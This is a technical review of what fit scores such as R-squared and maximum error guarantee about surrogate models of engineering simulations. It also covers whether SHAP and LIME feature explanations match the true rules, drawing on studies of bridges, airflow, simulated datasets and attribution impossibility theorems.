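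Knowing the form of both the model and the target can settle questions that the data alone leave open. If both are linear with no constant term, and the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is at least $1 - r$ times the sum of the squared coefficient errors. At $r = 0.99$, an R-squared of 0.9999 keeps each coefficient within 0.1 of the truth, but at $r = 1$ the bound is zero and no longer limits the coefficient errors. Berner and colleagues note that $m$ exact samples determine any one-variable polynomial of degree below $m$. If the model and the target are both such polynomials and match at $m$ different points, they are equal everywhere, including far outside the data.

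## Fast approximations of engineering simulations and their largest errors

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a faster approximation, called a surrogate model. Because a surrogate can be accurate on average and still predict badly for one design, many report the largest test error alongside R-squared. But both numbers come from the same test runs, so neither reflects errors at untested designs.

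### How engineers build a surrogate

Achhab, Jehel and Gatuingt (2025), in *Accelerating the Serviceability-Based Design of Reinforced Concrete Rail Bridges under Geometric Uncertainties*, studied a railway bridge 40 metres long. Builders sometimes have to move a pier because of an unexpected obstruction underground, and each change calls for new simulations. Achhab and colleagues wanted a quick way to predict the highest stress in the steel reinforcement, which is directly related to how wide the cracks in the concrete become. They worked in four steps:

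1. They chose four inputs: the positions of the three inner piers, each free to move along a 10-metre stretch, and the thickness of the deck, from 30 to 60 centimetres.
2. They ran the simulation on designs picked by Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses every slice once, which spreads the designs evenly.
3. They fitted seven surrogates to training sets of increasing size, from 50 to 300 runs.
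4. They validated each surrogate on 50 further runs.

Five of the seven approximations used *Kriging*, or Gaussian process regression, which predicts the output at a new input mainly from the outputs at nearby inputs. They differed in their polynomial trend, which ranged from a constant to degree four. The sixth was a *polynomial chaos expansion*, a sum of polynomials suited to the distribution of the inputs. The seventh was *support vector regression*, which ignores errors below a set size during fitting.

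The target function here is the simulation, not the physical object it models, and finding its value at any input takes one run. Run times vary enormously. In *Data-driven Uncertainty Quantification in Computational Human Head Models* (Upadhyay, Giovanis and colleagues, 2021), a single simulation of a rotating head takes several hours on a computing cluster. The team ran it 300 times to train surrogates, then evaluated the surrogates on 10,000 sets of brain-tissue properties. At three hours a run, simulating all 10,000 in sequence would have taken more than three years, so the team could check any individual prediction this way, but it was impractical to check them all.

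### Global and local measures

Engineers usually write Q² for R-squared on runs that played no part in training. Beside it they report the maximum absolute error, often divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of the simulation's outputs to give a relative maximum error. Over $n$ test runs,

$$\text{MaxAE} = \max_i |g(x_i) - f(x_i)|, \qquad \text{relative MaxAE} = \frac{\text{MaxAE}}{\sigma_f}.$$

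A surrogate's training and test scores can both be close to 1 even when it misses a much larger share of the variance on new inputs. Zemmour, Gloerfelt and Cinnella (2026, *CFD-driven symbolic regression of RANS transition models*) built surrogates for simulations of air flowing over a flat plate. The inputs were 21 adjustable coefficients, and there were 1,024 runs for each of four flow conditions, with a fifth of the runs kept for testing. One surrogate scored 0.9997 on its training runs and 0.993 on the test runs, so it missed 22 times as large a share of the variance on the test runs. They write that every score is above 0.998, but three of the eight Q² values in their table are lower.

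Global and local measures serve different users. Someone who wants the average stress over thousands of possible bridges needs a high Q², whereas someone who is going to build one bridge needs a limit on the error for that bridge. On a given test set, root mean squared error always ranks surrogates in the same order as Q², because both depend only on the mean squared error. The maximum can rank them differently. Since the squared errors add up to $n(1 - Q^2)\sigma_f^2$, the two measures constrain each other only loosely:

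$$\sqrt{1 - Q^2} \;\le\; \text{relative MaxAE} \;\le\; \sqrt{n(1 - Q^2)}.$$

The lower limit applies if all the errors have the same size and the upper limit if one run has the whole error.

With 300 training runs, most of the rail-bridge surrogates reached an R-squared of 0.98 to 0.99 on the 50 validation runs. At 0.99, the largest error could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.71 standard deviations, and at 0.98 from 0.14 to 1.0, so a surrogate with the lower R-squared could easily have the smaller maximum error. In practice, the same surrogate mostly did best on both average and maximum error. Kriging with a cubic trend had the lowest root mean squared error at every training size, and Achhab and colleagues describe its largest error as the lowest or near the lowest, which implies that at some sizes a surrogate with a worse average had a smaller maximum. They show the maximum errors in a graph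 but don't list the values.

More training data did not help every method. The polynomial expansion did well with 50 training runs but declined slightly beyond 200 and finished with a score of about 0.96. Support vector regression got worse between 150 and 250 runs and recovered at 300. With only 50 validation runs, small differences between the scores could be due to chance.

*Multielement polynomial chaos Kriging-based metamodelling for Bayesian inference of non-smooth systems* (García-Merino, Calvo-Jurado and colleagues, 2022) uses a much faster simulation, which takes 0.28 seconds a run and allowed 36,000 tests. The simulation predicts how quickly hydrogen escapes from heated steel, given the temperature and four properties of the defects that trap the gas. Some settings produce sharp peaks and others none, so the team divided the input space into regions and fitted a separate Kriging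 model in each. They divide the maximum error by the number of tests as well as by the standard deviation, which makes it look tiny. The results below are divided only by the standard deviation.

| Regions | Training runs | R-squared | Root mean squared error (standard deviations) | Largest error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 72,000 | 0.9991 | 0.031 | 0.91 |
| 72 | 108,000 | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 0.81 |
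| 108 | 72,036 | 0.9988 | 0.035 | 0.85 |
| 108 | 108,000 | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 0.60 |

The two surrogates with 108,000 training runs have nearly the same R-squared, but the largest error of one is a third bigger than that of the other. Which of the two surrogates with about 72,000 runs is better depends on the measure. Each of the four surrogates has a largest error 24 to 35 times its root mean squared error. If the errors were normally distributed, the largest of 36,000 would typically be about 4.3 times the root mean squared error, so these surrogates have rare errors far outside the usual range.

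The reversal is stronger in their test on the Drop-Wave function, which consists of circular waves of height 1 on a slowly rising slope. With 1,440 training runs, a single Kriging model scored 0.14 and had a largest error of 1.6 standard deviations. Splitting the input space into nine regions raised the score to 0.64 and the largest error to 2.6 standard deviations. This is probably because the single model learned the slope and missed the waves. A surrogate with exactly the right slope and no waves would score 0.14 and be off by at most the height of a wave, which is 1.3 standard deviations. A surrogate that includes waves can put a crest where the target has a trough and be off by twice that.

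### Fit and failure probability

Large errors do the most harm where a structure is close to failing, and failure usually happens at unusual inputs. Minini and Wasem (2025), in *A sampling method based on highest density regions*, compared two ways of choosing training inputs. The usual way draws them from the input distribution, which puts most of them near typical values. Their alternative spreads them evenly over the highest density region, the smallest region containing a set share of the probability, such as 99%. For each of seven engineering problems, they trained surrogates on 50 to 250 runs and repeated the experiment 100 times.

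One problem Minini and Wasem tested was a truss, a framework of bars, with ten uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 0.15%. With 250 training runs, Kriging surrogates trained in the usual way had a median Q² of 0.998, and those trained by their method, on evenly spread inputs, had 0.997. But the usual method was less accurate for failure. Its median error in the reliability index, which re-expresses the failure probability as a distance on the normal curve, was over 10%, compared with 1.8% for their method. For this truss, a 10% error in the index changes the failure probability by a factor of about 2.6, and a 1.8% error changes it by about a fifth.

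The training inputs account for much of this. Minini and Wasem drew 20,000 inputs with the usual method and 20,000 with their method, which spreads inputs evenly. Of these, 0.12% of the usual inputs and 1.48% of the evenly spread ones led to failure, so a training set of 250 contains on average 0.3 failures with the usual method and 3.7 with theirs. But Q² hardly changes with accuracy in the failure region, because only about one in 700 test inputs falls there.

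The two kinds of design also differ in how well they support *leave-one-out validation*. Engineers who cannot spare separate test runs can use this method to predict each training run from the rest and average the squared errors. On a two-input test function, a Kriging surrogate trained on 300 evenly spread inputs had a leave-one-out score of 0.9999995 but a Q² of 0.9973 on inputs from the real distribution. The usual design had a lower leave-one-out score, 0.9993, and a higher Q², 0.9986. Minini and Wasem therefore warn that leave-one-out scores can underestimate the error outside the region the training inputs came from.

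### How much each input matters

A surrogate's user may want to know which inputs deserve attention, for example which material property to measure more precisely. The *total-effect index* $S_i$ of an input is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed. To compare a surrogate's indices $\tilde S_i$ with those of the simulation, Minini and Wasem calculate the relative sensitivity index error:

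$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum_i |\tilde S_i - S_i|}{\sum_i |S_i|}.$$

If the target is $10x_1 + x_2$, with independent inputs of equal variance, its sensitivity indices are 0.99 and 0.01. A surrogate that leaves out $x_2$ has indices of 1 and 0, so the error is 0.02. Like R-squared, the measure therefore gives only a small penalty for leaving out an input that contributes little. Its penalty for using the wrong input is much larger than R-squared's. If the target is $x_1$, the model is $x_2$ and their correlation is 0.99, R-squared is 0.98. The target's indices are then 0.02 and 0, the model's are 0 and 0.02, and the sensitivity index error is 2, or 200%.

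But the index has no sign. For independent inputs, the functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ have identical indices, so the error between their indices is zero even though R-squared is −1. The measure can therefore detect attribution misalignment in size or rank but not in direction.

Minini and Wasem estimated the sensitivity indices from random samples, so even an exact surrogate would have a small error. They counted a surrogate as matching the simulation if its error was below a level that an exact one would exceed only 1% of the time. Over six problems, about 85% of the polynomial chaos surrogates passed, and 82% to 83% of those combining polynomial chaos with Kriging did. The choice of training inputs made almost no difference to either type. Of the ordinary Kriging surrogates, 50% passed with evenly spread inputs and 43% with the usual ones, but the evenly spread inputs also produced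 more very poor results. Minini and Wasem conclude that their sampling method has essentially no effect on the sensitivity indices.

In individual cases, a higher Q² did not always mean a smaller sensitivity index error. On the two-input test function, evenly spread inputs lowered the Q² of the combined surrogate from 0.9991 to 0.9975 but cut its index error from 0.006 to 0.0006. Both measures got worse for the plain polynomial surrogate, with Q² falling from 0.81 to 0.49 and the index error rising from 0.03 to 0.20. Each figure comes from a single surrogate, so some of the difference may be sampling noise.

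The comparison also requires the simulation's own sensitivity indices, which can take too long to compute. One of the seven problems was a retaining wall beside an excavation, whose simulation takes several minutes per run. Minini and Wasem left it out of the sensitivity results because they could not run it enough times to establish the correct values.

### How many tests it takes to find a rare error

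The largest error in a test is a lower limit on the true maximum, and it can only grow as tests are added. It may be far too low. Suppose a surrogate is badly wrong in a region that contains one input in 100,000, like the model with the rare large error. If the share of bad inputs is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all miss them is $(1 - p)^n$. For 10,000 tests this is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

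The model with the rare large error has a true R-squared of 0.999, but no test of 10,000 inputs can return that score. Nine times out of ten, the test will miss the region with the error and give an R-squared of 1 and a largest error of 0. Most of the remaining tests will hit the region once and give an R-squared of 0.99.

To find out how many tests would be enough for a 95% chance of a hit, set the chance of missing to 0.05 and take logarithms:

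$$n\ln(1 - p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1 - p)$ is close to $-p$, so $n \approx 3/p$. If $p$ is one in 100,000, $n$ is about 300,000 tests. These would take about a day with the hydrogen simulation, at 0.28 seconds each, and about a century with the head simulation, at three hours each.

Solving the same equation for $p$ shows that if $n$ tests produce no failures, $p$ is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a larger $p$ would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This limit also applies to the share of inputs whose error is larger than the largest one observed, so engineers don't need to set a failure threshold in advance.

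| Simulation | Test runs | Chance of missing a region of 1 in 100,000 | Upper limit on the share of inputs with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail bridge, Achhab and colleagues | 50 | 99.95% | 5.8% |
| Air flow, Zemmour and colleagues | about 205 | 99.8% | 1.5% |
| Retaining wall, Minini and Wasem | 10,000 | 90% | 0.03% |
| Hydrogen, García-Merino and colleagues | 36,000 | 70% | 0.008% |
| Truss, Minini and Wasem | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.0003% |

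These figures assume that the test runs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the surrogate will be used on. For the rail bridge, they mean that up to about one design in 17 could have a larger error than any of the 50 in the validation set. The rule does not limit how large those errors could be. Maximum errors are also hard to compare between studies with different numbers of test runs. If errors are normally distributed, the largest of 50 is typically 2.5 times the root mean squared error, while the largest of 36,000 is typically 4.3 times.

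### Adaptive sampling and proven bounds

Engineers needn't choose their tests at random. In *adaptive sampling*, they choose each new run based on the results of earlier ones. Kriging suits this because it estimates its own uncertainty at every input, so engineers can run the simulation next where the estimated uncertainty is highest. When the concern is failure, they can choose a run close to the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe designs. If a method makes tests 1,000 times as likely to land in a bad region, a region that covers one in 100,000 inputs receives one test in 100 on average, and about 300 tests give a 95% chance of hitting it.

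Minini and Wasem accept that adaptive methods are substantially more efficient when an engineer cares about a single kind of failure, but they see fixed designs as more useful when the same surrogate has to serve several purposes. They used an adaptive method to calculate the reference value for the retaining wall's failure probability, 0.1%, because ordinary random sampling would have taken too many runs. Compared with that reference, their own surrogates had median errors of 4% to 7% in the reliability index at every training size.

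Adaptive sampling works if large errors come with some warning, such as a wide gap between runs or a steep change in the outputs, but a narrow spike that no run has touched gives no warning. The uncertainty estimate in Kriging depends on where the runs are and how smoothly their outputs vary, so it can be low right next to such a spike. Methods also differ in how they divide runs between known trouble spots and unexplored areas. Fuhg (2019), in *Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies*, compared a wide range of them for Kriging. On several benchmark functions, including ones with only one input, some methods failed to reach the target accuracy. Adaptively chosen test points do not follow the input distribution, so the $3/n$ rule does not apply to them directly.

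Proven error bounds can cover untested inputs, but they rest on assumptions about the simulation. The Lipschitz bound takes the largest error found in the test and adds an allowance for the gaps between test points. If the bridge's four inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, a regular grid needs about 10,000 runs to keep that allowance to 0.1, and 100 million to keep it to 0.01. The constant is unknown for most simulations, although it can sometimes be derived from physical laws. García-Merino and colleagues adapt a theorem that bounds the expected largest error of their Kriging surrogates over the whole domain. The theorem applies to simulations that behave like the random functions assumed in Kriging. It gives the rate at which the error shrinks as runs are added, but doesn't give the size of the error for any particular surrogate.

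Engineers who will act on only a few predictions can more simply run the simulation at those inputs. Zemmour and colleagues did this when they used their surrogates to search for a better formula for the onset of turbulence. They sorted the 72 candidates from the search into groups of similar formulas and ran the full simulation on one representative of each group before choosing. Engineers can't check a failure probability this way, because it depends on the surrogate's predictions over the whole input distribution.

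## Feature explanations compared with the truth on 81 simulated datasets

Many researchers train a model to predict an outcome, such as whether a customer will leave, and then use an explanation method to see which features (input variables) the model relies on. Some treat the result as a fact about the customers, which is safe only if the model uses the features in the same way as the true rule that determines the outcome. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with the true rules on 81 simulated datasets where those rules were known. The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

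### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates interventional Shapley values, with the model's average prediction as the baseline. Each feature's value is its average contribution as the features of, say, one person become known one at a time. At each stage, SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from people in a background sample, runs the model on each resulting input and averages the outputs. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction. With many features, there are too many groups of known features to evaluate, so a common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of groups.

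LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around the person instead:

1. Generate artificial inputs by randomly varying the person's features.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each a weight of $\exp(-d^2/2\nu^2)$, where $d$ is its distance from the person and $\nu$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear regression to the weighted outputs and report its coefficients.

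A SHAP value is the amount a feature adds to a prediction relative to the average prediction, while a LIME coefficient is a slope. For the function $3x$ at $x = 2$, with a mean input of zero, SHAP gives 6 and LIME gives about 3. Wang and colleagues prove that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model as the number of artificial inputs grows. Their proof assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that LIME uses their exact values. By default, LIME first groups the values into ranges.

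LIME smooths over fine detail, as does the line fitting that Chetan and colleagues used on neural fields. With its default settings, LIME would therefore miss the ripple model's negative slopes.

### How researchers read the explanations

Researchers usually draw two kinds of conclusion from SHAP. They conclude that a feature raises the prediction if its SHAP values increase with the feature's value, and that it is important if its SHAP values are large on average, ignoring sign.

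Both describe the model. To show how they can mislead, Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 people deciding whether to download an app. They trained an XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, that classified about 72% of test cases correctly. Peer influence had the largest average SHAP value. But in the rule that generated the data, the coefficient was 0.8 for peer influence and −2 for privacy concern, on a scale chosen to make the coefficients comparable. Someone who took the model's ranking as a fact about the people would have wrongly concluded that peer influence mattered most to them.

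They then reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. Nearly all (97.8%) discussed feature importance, and 75.4% discussed direction. In 77 papers (42.5%), the researchers treated explanations as facts about the data, for example by writing that positive SHAP values show a variable's "facilitative effect" on the real outcome. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies 54% among the rest.

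A paper counted toward the 42.5% only if it made claims about the real outcome, based recommendations on them and gave no warning that the explanations described the model. A language model helped with the coding, and the team settled disagreements between it and the human coders. A paper also needed a severity rating of 4 from the language model, but the scale in the published instructions stops at 3, so the exact rule is unclear. The team stopped the general search at 150 papers and added all those it found in leading journals. Because this sample wasn't random, 42.5% is not an estimate for the whole field.

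### Direction and strength alignment

To compare explanations with the truth, Wang and colleagues defined one measure for each kind of conclusion. *Direction alignment* is about what happens when one feature changes. Let $e_j(x)$ be the attribution of feature $j$ at input $x$, and let $x^{+\delta}$ be the same input with feature $j$ raised by $\delta$ and the others unchanged. The two changes to compare are

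$$\Delta e = e_j(x^{+\delta}) - e_j(x), \qquad \Delta f = f(x^{+\delta}) - f(x).$$

The explanation is correct for this change if $\Delta e$ and $\Delta f$ have the same sign. If the true output barely moves, the attribution must barely move too. The score for feature $j$ is the share of correct answers over $n$ cases and a set $D$ of changes:

$$\rho_{\text{dir},j} = \frac{1}{n|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\delta \in D} I_{ij}(\delta),$$

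where $I_{ij}(\delta)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For SHAP, they moved each feature up and down by one, two and three standard deviations. A LIME coefficient is already a slope, so they multiplied it by a small $\delta$ to get $\Delta e$.

*Strength alignment* compares two rankings of the features by importance, one from explaining the learned model and one from explaining the target with the same method. It is the Spearman rank correlation,

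$$\rho_{\text{strength}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j (R_j - R^*_j)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $R_j$ and $R^*_j$ are the ranks of feature $j$ for the model and the target, and $d$ is the number of features. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

For example, let the target be $10x_1 + 1.1x_2 + x_3$, with independent, normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the SHAP scores of two possible models.

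| Learned model | R-squared | Direction alignment of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1 + x_2 + 1.1x_3$ | 0.9998 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| $10x_1 + 1.1x_2 - x_3$ | 0.96 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The first model swaps the ranks of the two minor features. This error is trivial, but it lowers the strength alignment to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5 because the squared rank differences add up to 2. The second model has the wrong sign for $x_3$, which does not affect strength alignment because that measure ignores sign. The model that uses the wrong one of two inputs with correlation 0.99 has an R-squared of 0.98 but fails on both measures. Its direction alignment is 0 for each input, and its strength alignment is −1.

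### Results on the 81 datasets

Each dataset has 5,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome. The rule adds up the features, some of their squares and some products of two features, all with random coefficients between −1 and 1. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Wang and colleagues labelled a case "yes" if the total was positive. They varied four factors, each with three levels, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations:

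- the number of features (10, 20 or 30)
- the number of squares (0, 5 or 10)
- the number of products (0, 5 or 10)
- the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1)

For each dataset, they used 80% of the cases to train several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and kept the one with the best validation performance. They then explained 100 test cases per model.

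Alignment was high on average, and higher for SHAP than for LIME, but both methods did much worse on some datasets. At worst, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, which with ten features means that a typical feature is about three places from its correct rank. LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5, close to what guessing would achieve.

To study the effect of accuracy, they trained 12 more models per dataset, three in each of four accuracy bands from 0.70–0.75 to 0.85–0.90. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 from one band to the next, or about 0.31 from the lowest to the highest. They varied accuracy by changing the amount of training data and the model settings, and these changes may also affect alignment in other ways.

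Correlation between features reduced alignment more than any other data property. Only one pair of features was correlated in each dataset, but in 27 of the 81 the correlation was 1, so one feature was an exact copy of the other. As in the hand-built examples, the data then determine only the sum of the two coefficients. If the true coefficients are 0.8 and −0.3, a model with 0.25 for each fits just as well but gets the sign of the second wrong, so some of the misalignment was unavoidable.

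### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A single accurate model is only one member of the Rashomon set. The idea goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who coined the term *Rashomon effect* in 2001, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one found:

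$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, g : L(g) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,L(g_{\text{best}}) \,\}.$$

If the best mean squared error is 0.010 and the tolerance is 5%, the set contains every model with an error of up to 0.0105.

Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin instead. They took the ten best models for each dataset, all with accuracies within three percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by average SHAP value. In one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked 1st in one model and 11th in another. Across all datasets, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20, but for some features it was much larger.

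A three-point margin is generous when the fit is very good. If one model is right in 98% of cases and another in 95%, the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Their disagreement about the features might come from the second model's mistakes rather than from two equally good ways of fitting the data.

A researcher choosing between near-optimal models can also pick the one whose explanation they prefer. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures this risk by finding the feature that ranks among the top few in the largest share of these models, then subtracting that share from 1. If income is in the top five for eight of ten models, and no other feature appears as often, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 still leaves some room for choice, since it guarantees only that all the models have one top feature in common.

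### Averaging explanations and checking their agreement

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by averaging them across all ten models, but their two accounts of the result conflict. According to the main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, while according to the appendix, it made alignment significantly worse. In both accounts, cases of poor alignment remained.

Averaging cancels errors that differ at random between models, but not errors the models share. It also cannot recover information that the data lack. Suppose the target depends on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. If half the models use $x_1$ and half use $x_2$, the averaged explanation gives both variables equal credit. Averaging more models would make this result more stable but not more accurate.

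Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related limit. No feature ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete (free of ties) if retraining can produce two good models that rank features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, but being faithful to the first requires putting $j$ above $k$, and being faithful to the second requires the reverse. Completeness rules out a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties for features that the data cannot separate. Such a tie accurately summarizes the evidence, but it is still wrong when the known target uses only one of the two features.

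Agreement between models' feature rankings was a more useful warning sign. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the rankings of every pair of models and averaged the results. Datasets with higher agreement had better strength alignment, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement in the models' predictions barely correlated with strength alignment (0.09 and 0.02). Researchers can also use the ranking check on real data, because it does not require knowing the target.

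The correlation is much weaker for direction, at 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. This is unsurprising, because two models can rank a feature equally high and use it in opposite directions. High agreement does not prove that an explanation is right, since ten models can all make the same mistake. Low agreement is more informative, because models that disagree about the ranking can't all be right.

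### Faults of the model and faults of the explainer

Direction alignment does not separate faults of the model from faults of the explainer. Consider the target $x_1 + x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean 0, and a learned model that matches it exactly. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$. If $x_1$ rises by $\delta$,

$$\Delta e = \delta\left(1 + \frac{x_2}{2}\right), \qquad \Delta f = \delta(1 + x_2).$$

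These have opposite signs whenever $x_2$ is between −2 and −1, because SHAP assigns half the effect of the product to $x_2$. If $x_2$ is normally distributed with variance 1, this happens in about 14% of cases. So even a perfect model with exact SHAP values would have a direction alignment of only about 0.86 for $x_1$. Products of this kind occur in 54 of the 81 datasets.

Strength alignment avoids this problem by applying the same explainer to the model and the target. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) similarly obtains its reference values by running SHAP on the program that generates the data. The low strength scores for SHAP are therefore better evidence of faulty models than the low direction scores. Random error in the SHAP estimates could also lower the scores, but alignment did not change significantly when Wang and colleagues enlarged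 the background sample from 500 to 2,000.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests KernelSHAP and LIME on a model whose exact feature importances can be read directly. KernelSHAP ordered about 86% of feature pairs correctly with 25 samples and about 94% with 500. LIME levelled off at about 81% however many samples it used, and found only about six of the ten most important features. The test involved no learned approximation of a target, so the errors come from the explainers or from differences in how they define importance. Some of LIME's poor alignment on the 81 datasets may have the same causes.

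Scoring explanations only against the true rule cannot separate the two faults. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that such scoring gives the same explanation a high score for two models that make similar predictions but weight their features differently.

### What a near-perfect fit guarantees

Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for alignment. The trend across the accuracy bands supports the claim that it is necessary, but not as a strict rule. A model that adds a large constant to the true total will misclassify many cases but have exactly the right SHAP values, because the constant cancels.

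The bands also stop at 0.90, well short of a perfect fit. In a dataset with ten independent features and no squares or products, noise typically changes about 2% of the labels, so even the target function would have an accuracy of only about 0.98. A model in the highest band makes five to eight times as many mistakes. The trend up to 0.90 therefore does not show how often explanations fail when accuracy is near the ceiling set by noise.

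Perfect accuracy would not show that a model has learned the target function, because accuracy depends only on whether the total is above or below zero. For example, a model that returns the cube of the true total classifies every case correctly, but its feature attributions differ from the target's.

R-squared gives a stronger guarantee if the features are independent. Let $e = g - f$ be the model's error. Shapley values are linear, so the difference between the model's attributions and the target's is the attribution of $e$. For observational Shapley values, each contribution in the average has the form

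$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid X_{S \cup \{i\}}] - \mathbb{E}[e \mid X_S],$$

the change in the expected error when feature $i$ becomes known. Its mean square is at most the mean square of $e$. Averaging the contributions with Shapley weights cannot increase this limit, so

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi_i^g - \phi_i^f)^2\bigr]} \;\le\; \text{RMSE}.$$

With an R-squared of 0.999 and a target variance of 1, the typical attribution error for each feature is at most 0.032. When the features are independent, interventional and observational values coincide, so this limit also applies to SHAP. Features of nearly equal importance can still swap ranks, as in the table above, but an important feature's value cannot be badly wrong on average.

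The guarantee for interventional values fails when features are dependent. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that these values can then differ by any amount between models that are close on the data. The wrong-input model has a root mean squared error of only 0.14, but a typical attribution error of 1. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe how a developer can exploit SHAP's use of feature combinations that never occur in the data. A model can rely entirely on a sensitive feature for real people but behave differently on these artificial inputs, so that SHAP assigns the feature zero attribution.

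Shuffling one input, as described earlier, tests the fit on such combinations. Miroshnikov and colleagues use a related distribution, in which each input takes some features from one case and the rest from another, and every way of dividing the features is equally likely. With two features, half of the inputs are ordinary cases and half mix two cases. The wrong-input model has an R-squared of −0.01 on this distribution, midway between its scores on the original and shuffled data.

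All of these guarantees hold only on average. Guaranteeing the attributions at a particular input requires a limit on the model's largest error. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) states its continuity condition for attributions in terms of this largest error. For exact SHAP values, the attribution error at any input is at most twice the model's largest error on the inputs where SHAP runs it. The model with the rare large error has an R-squared of 0.999, but at the affected inputs the sum of its SHAP values is too high by about ten standard deviations.

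### Different functions with equal attributions

Matching attributions do not prove that a model has learned the target either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that, like SHAP, are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

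The simplest example has one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. At $x = 0$, the functions $x$ and $-x$ both have an attribution of 0, although one is rising and the other is falling. To get any other attribution, we can keep a function unchanged near the input of interest and raise or lower it further away until its average gives the desired value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, if the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition.

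Nobody can therefore reliably tell from such an attribution whether raising a feature will raise the output. For any decision rule based on the attribution alone, the worst-case chances of recognising a rising function and a falling one add up to at most 1, a total that random guessing also reaches.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so they considered the average over a simple class of functions, $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$. For suitable baselines, the attribution at $x = 1$ and the slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output. The predictions were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

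Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions at other inputs. They show that whether it does so depends on what one already knows about the model. SHAP is informative for sufficiently shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited size. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative with tight enough limits on slope and curvature.

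These results concern attributions at a limited number of inputs. If a complete method gave the model and the target equal attributions at every possible input, the sums would match everywhere, so the functions could differ only by a constant. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model's behaviour by running it many times on changed inputs instead.

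## Image classifiers trained on planted features

To test an explanation method on images, researchers often put a known feature into each image and train a network to classify the images by it. If the network is highly accurate, they assume that it uses the planted feature. They then count an explanation as right if it highlights the feature's pixels and wrong if it highlights others. For example, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 images of tetrominoes, the four-square pieces from Tetris, on noisy backgrounds and treats each piece's pixels as the correct explanation. The accuracy score is the only evidence that the network uses those pixels.

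### A perfect score from half of the features

*AttributionLab* gives a small counterexample. The dataset has two classes with one image each. One image shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image are relevant by design. The trained network had 100% accuracy on these two images.

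The researchers then split each image into two, one with the central object and one with the edge object. The network was 100% accurate on the edge objects but only 50% accurate on the central ones, which is no better than guessing. An explanation that highlighted only the edge objects would have been right about this network, but it would have been marked down for missing the central ones if it were judged against the designed features.

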